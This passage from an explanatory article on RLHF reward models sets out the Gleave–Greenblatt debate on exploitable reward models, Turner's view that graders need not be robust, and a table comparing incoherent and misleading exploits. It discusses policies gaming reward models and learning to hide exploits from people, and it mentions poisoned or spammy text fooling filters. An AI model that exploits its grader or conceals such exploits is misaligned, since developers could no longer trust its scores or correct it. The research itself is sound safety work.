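Defences have had mixed results. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting Go programs. The protected programs withstood the known adversaries, but new adversaries exploited qualitatively different weaknesses. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR AI, found that larger language models were clearly more robust than smaller ones if their training included attacks, but hardly more robust if they had trained only on clean data.

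Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust before AI could transform society, a 45% chance that they would do it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. These estimates use a lenient standard, since *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit these systems to catastrophic effect.

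None of this is specific to gibberish, since a policy that fooled its reward model with a persuasive falsehood would fit the first row of the table just as well. Gleave accepts that most known adversarial examples look like incompetence, and he doesn't expect them to cause a catastrophe directly. He worries about a capable system that gets high ratings from its helpers while pursuing some other goal. A policy that writes only gibberish isn't that kind of system, because its output does nothing.

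Incoherent text would be more dangerous if a policy could add a few odd tokens to a harmful but competent response and get a high score for it. No experiment in ordinary training has produced this, but Tamber and colleagues' token edits suggest that such tokens exist.

### Does the problem reduce to collecting more labels?

Greenblatt commented on both of FAR AI's 2023 posts, and Gleave replied each time. Greenblatt argued that a vulnerable reward model does little harm beyond lowering sample efficiency, so the developer needs more human labels to reach the same quality. In his account, the policy exploits an error, people rate the results poorly, and the reward model is retrained to correct that error, after which the policy finds another. The reward model never becomes robust in general, but it only has to score the current policy's responses correctly. Greenblatt thought RLHF's sample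 efficiency was already adequate and was improving as models grew.

In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave mostly conceded the point for ordinary RLHF with fresh labels. At worst, he wrote, the process would never converge and the policy would move from one adversarial example to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He expected enough data and some tuning to make it work in practice.

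Gleave still thought that sample efficiency could matter a great deal, because the number of labels needed might grow exponentially rather than linearly with the number of quirks a response can have. With 20 quirks that can occur in any combination, 20 corrections may be enough if the reward model can learn about each quirk separately, but if every combination needs its own correction, the total is 2²⁰, or about a million. If that many were needed, he remarked, a developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

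He also doubted that RLHF would work as well on harder tasks. Current training mostly brings out abilities that the model already has from imitating text. To exceed human performance, a policy would need far more RL, and people might not be able to supply labels fast enough. For some tasks, the responses would be too complicated for anyone to label, so Greenblatt's cycle would have no correcting step. Gleave himself suggested a partial solution. A reward model might learn to output "I don't know" on strange inputs and pass them to a more elaborate procedure. Learning to do this should be easier than learning to judge every input correctly. Disagreement within an ensemble could provide the "I don't know" signal for some incoherent responses.

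They also disagreed about what a policy learns while it is exploiting an error. In the earlier thread, Gleave said his central concern was that mistakenly rewarding bad behaviour might build up a part of the policy that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might only train it to hide better. Greenblatt didn't see why a policy that had occasionally learned to exploit a reward model would generalize differently because of that. In the later exchange, Gleave said the point could go either way and was not central to his view.

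Gleave proposed rolling back the policy as a safeguard. The developer trains the policy against the current reward model, has people label the results, and updates the reward model with those labels. The developer then returns to the earlier checkpoint and trains again, repeating the cycle until people approve of the outcome. The policy the developer keeps has never been rewarded for an exploit that people noticed. This would take more labels and compute, and it wouldn't help against misleading answers, because the cycle ends when people approve.

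Later experiments have settled part of the dispute. Retraining stopped Bukharin and colleagues' attack and made ordinary training more stable, which is roughly what Greenblatt would predict. Tamber and colleagues found that training against one attack often gave little protection against another, but Greenblatt never claimed otherwise. Gleave was right on a smaller point. Greenblatt had suggested that DPO, which has no separate reward model, should remove the problem, while Gleave suspected it would only become implicit. Rafailov and colleagues later found that DPO policies overoptimize too.

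Greenblatt assumed low stakes, where no single bad response is a disaster and the developer has time to correct mistakes. He noted that a reward model that was always right would be valuable for blocking very bad outputs as they occur. Correcting such outputs afterward may be too late.

### When nobody reads the output

Greenblatt's cycle also requires somebody to look at the responses. Developers use reward models and language-model judges to filter training data, choose among several answers and grade other models, largely to avoid reading everything themselves. A program that only compares scores can miss nonsense that would be obvious to a person, as the success of "Thought Process:" and of Zheng and colleagues' constant text showed.

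Selection also concentrates rare exploits. Suppose a developer scores a large pool of documents and keeps the top 0.1%. If one document in 100,000 is gibberish that outscores everything else, gibberish makes up 1% of what the developer keeps. Checking for this by reading a random sample of the kept documents takes little effort. A sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including gibberish, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

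The same check works less well for misleading text. If 1% of the documents are misleading and a reader recognizes 30% of those, the reader must read about 1,000 documents to have a 95% chance of recognizing even one. The reader would also approve more than twice as many misleading documents as they caught, and would probably underestimate the problem.

Using another model instead of people to read the responses brings back part of the risk. Llama 405B, for instance, confirmed far fewer of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on Llama-Nemotron than people did.

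An ordinary chat model almost never writes gibberish, so a pool of its answers will contain very little. The risk is greater with text from outsiders who benefit from a high score, such as spammers, people who poison training data, and developers who want a better place on a leaderboard. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* gives the example of a spam email, which is still spam after someone appends a handful of tokens to it. If those tokens fool a filter, the whole message gets through, including the part meant to influence the reader. In such cases, an incoherent exploit can do more harm than a subtle one, because the attacker can find it by automated search and reuse it.

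### A policy that isn't trying to fool its grader

Gleave's argument assumes that the main system will exploit a vulnerable helper if it can. In late 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned whether it has to. His essay *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* is one of several in which he criticizes designs where an agent chooses whichever plan a grader rates highest. Such an agent in effect searches for the grader's worst errors, and Turner doubted that anyone could build a grader to withstand that. He concluded that developers should avoid creating that search rather than try to perfect the grader.

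He compares two ways for a mother to get her child to work hard at school. In the first, the child cares about how highly she would rate his plans, so he has a reason to look for plans that she overrates, and the cleverer he is, the more of them he'll find. In the second, he cares about the work itself. His mother's judgement may have just as many flaws, but he has no reason to exploit them. Her judgement had to be good enough to help form his values, but it doesn't have to withstand later attempts by him to exploit it.

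RL complicates the comparison because training searches for high-scoring responses whatever the policy's goals. But it can only find responses the policy writes, as Lyu and colleagues' results on exposure illustrate, so a reward model can have severe errors that never affect training. Scoring TOMPA's gibberish highly may be one such error when the policy starts from readable text. This supports Turner's claim that a grader doesn't need to be robust everywhere.

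The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable optimizer might search for the errors itself. A policy that reasons before it answers can consider several responses and write the one it predicts the grader will accept. A false proof that ordinary sampling would almost never produce could then become common, because the policy would construct it on purpose. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* offers some support by linking exploiting an evaluator to being able to predict it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty might not prevent such a policy from doing this.

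Turner can answer that the ability to search doesn't give a policy a reason to search. The second child would not start deceiving his mother just because he had become cleverer. The disagreement depends on whether training on imperfect rewards produces policies that aim to do the task or to get a high score, and the experiments described so far don't settle that.

If rewards shape a policy's aims as Turner suggests, though, the content of an exploit matters. A policy rewarded for gibberish learns to write gibberish, which is useless for anything else, but a policy rewarded for an answer that fooled a labeler may learn something more general that it could apply in other tasks, such as predicting what labelers fail to check. Misleading exploits would then be more dangerous to reward, even by accident. This is only an argument, and simpler habits, such as handling easy inputs well, could explain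 most of what the policy learned in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

### The three kinds compared

Misleading exploits are the greater concern when people read the responses and can correct the labels, because these exploits survive correction. When a program filters or grades text unsupervised and a single failure would do serious harm, incoherent exploits deserve at least as much attention. They are easier to search for, and the evidence that they exist is currently much stronger. Well-known exploits based on length, flattery and confidence fall between the two kinds. The table marks whether each cell rests mainly on experiments and observed cases or on argument.

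| | Incoherent | Familiar natural-looking | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible to a reader? | Yes, if a person reads it; a model used as judge may miss it (evidence) | Partly; length is easy to count, but users often like flattery (evidence) | Often not within a few minutes; the cause of the best-known result is disputed (evidence) |
| Flagged by ensembles? | Often, though the attacks tested were trained to cause disagreement (evidence) | Partly; averaging several reward models more than halved the growth in length and sycophancy (evidence) | Unlikely if the models learned the same mistake (argument) |
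| Corrected by more labels? | Yes for the kinds already found, but other attacks still work (evidence) | Only if labelers don't share the bias and the pairs separate the feature from quality (argument) | Not if the same people supply the labels (argument) |
| Likely harm if missed | A useless policy, or a filter that lets harmful text through (argument) | Wasted time from padding; false beliefs and bad decisions from flattery (evidence) | False beliefs, and training that rewards more of the same (argument) |
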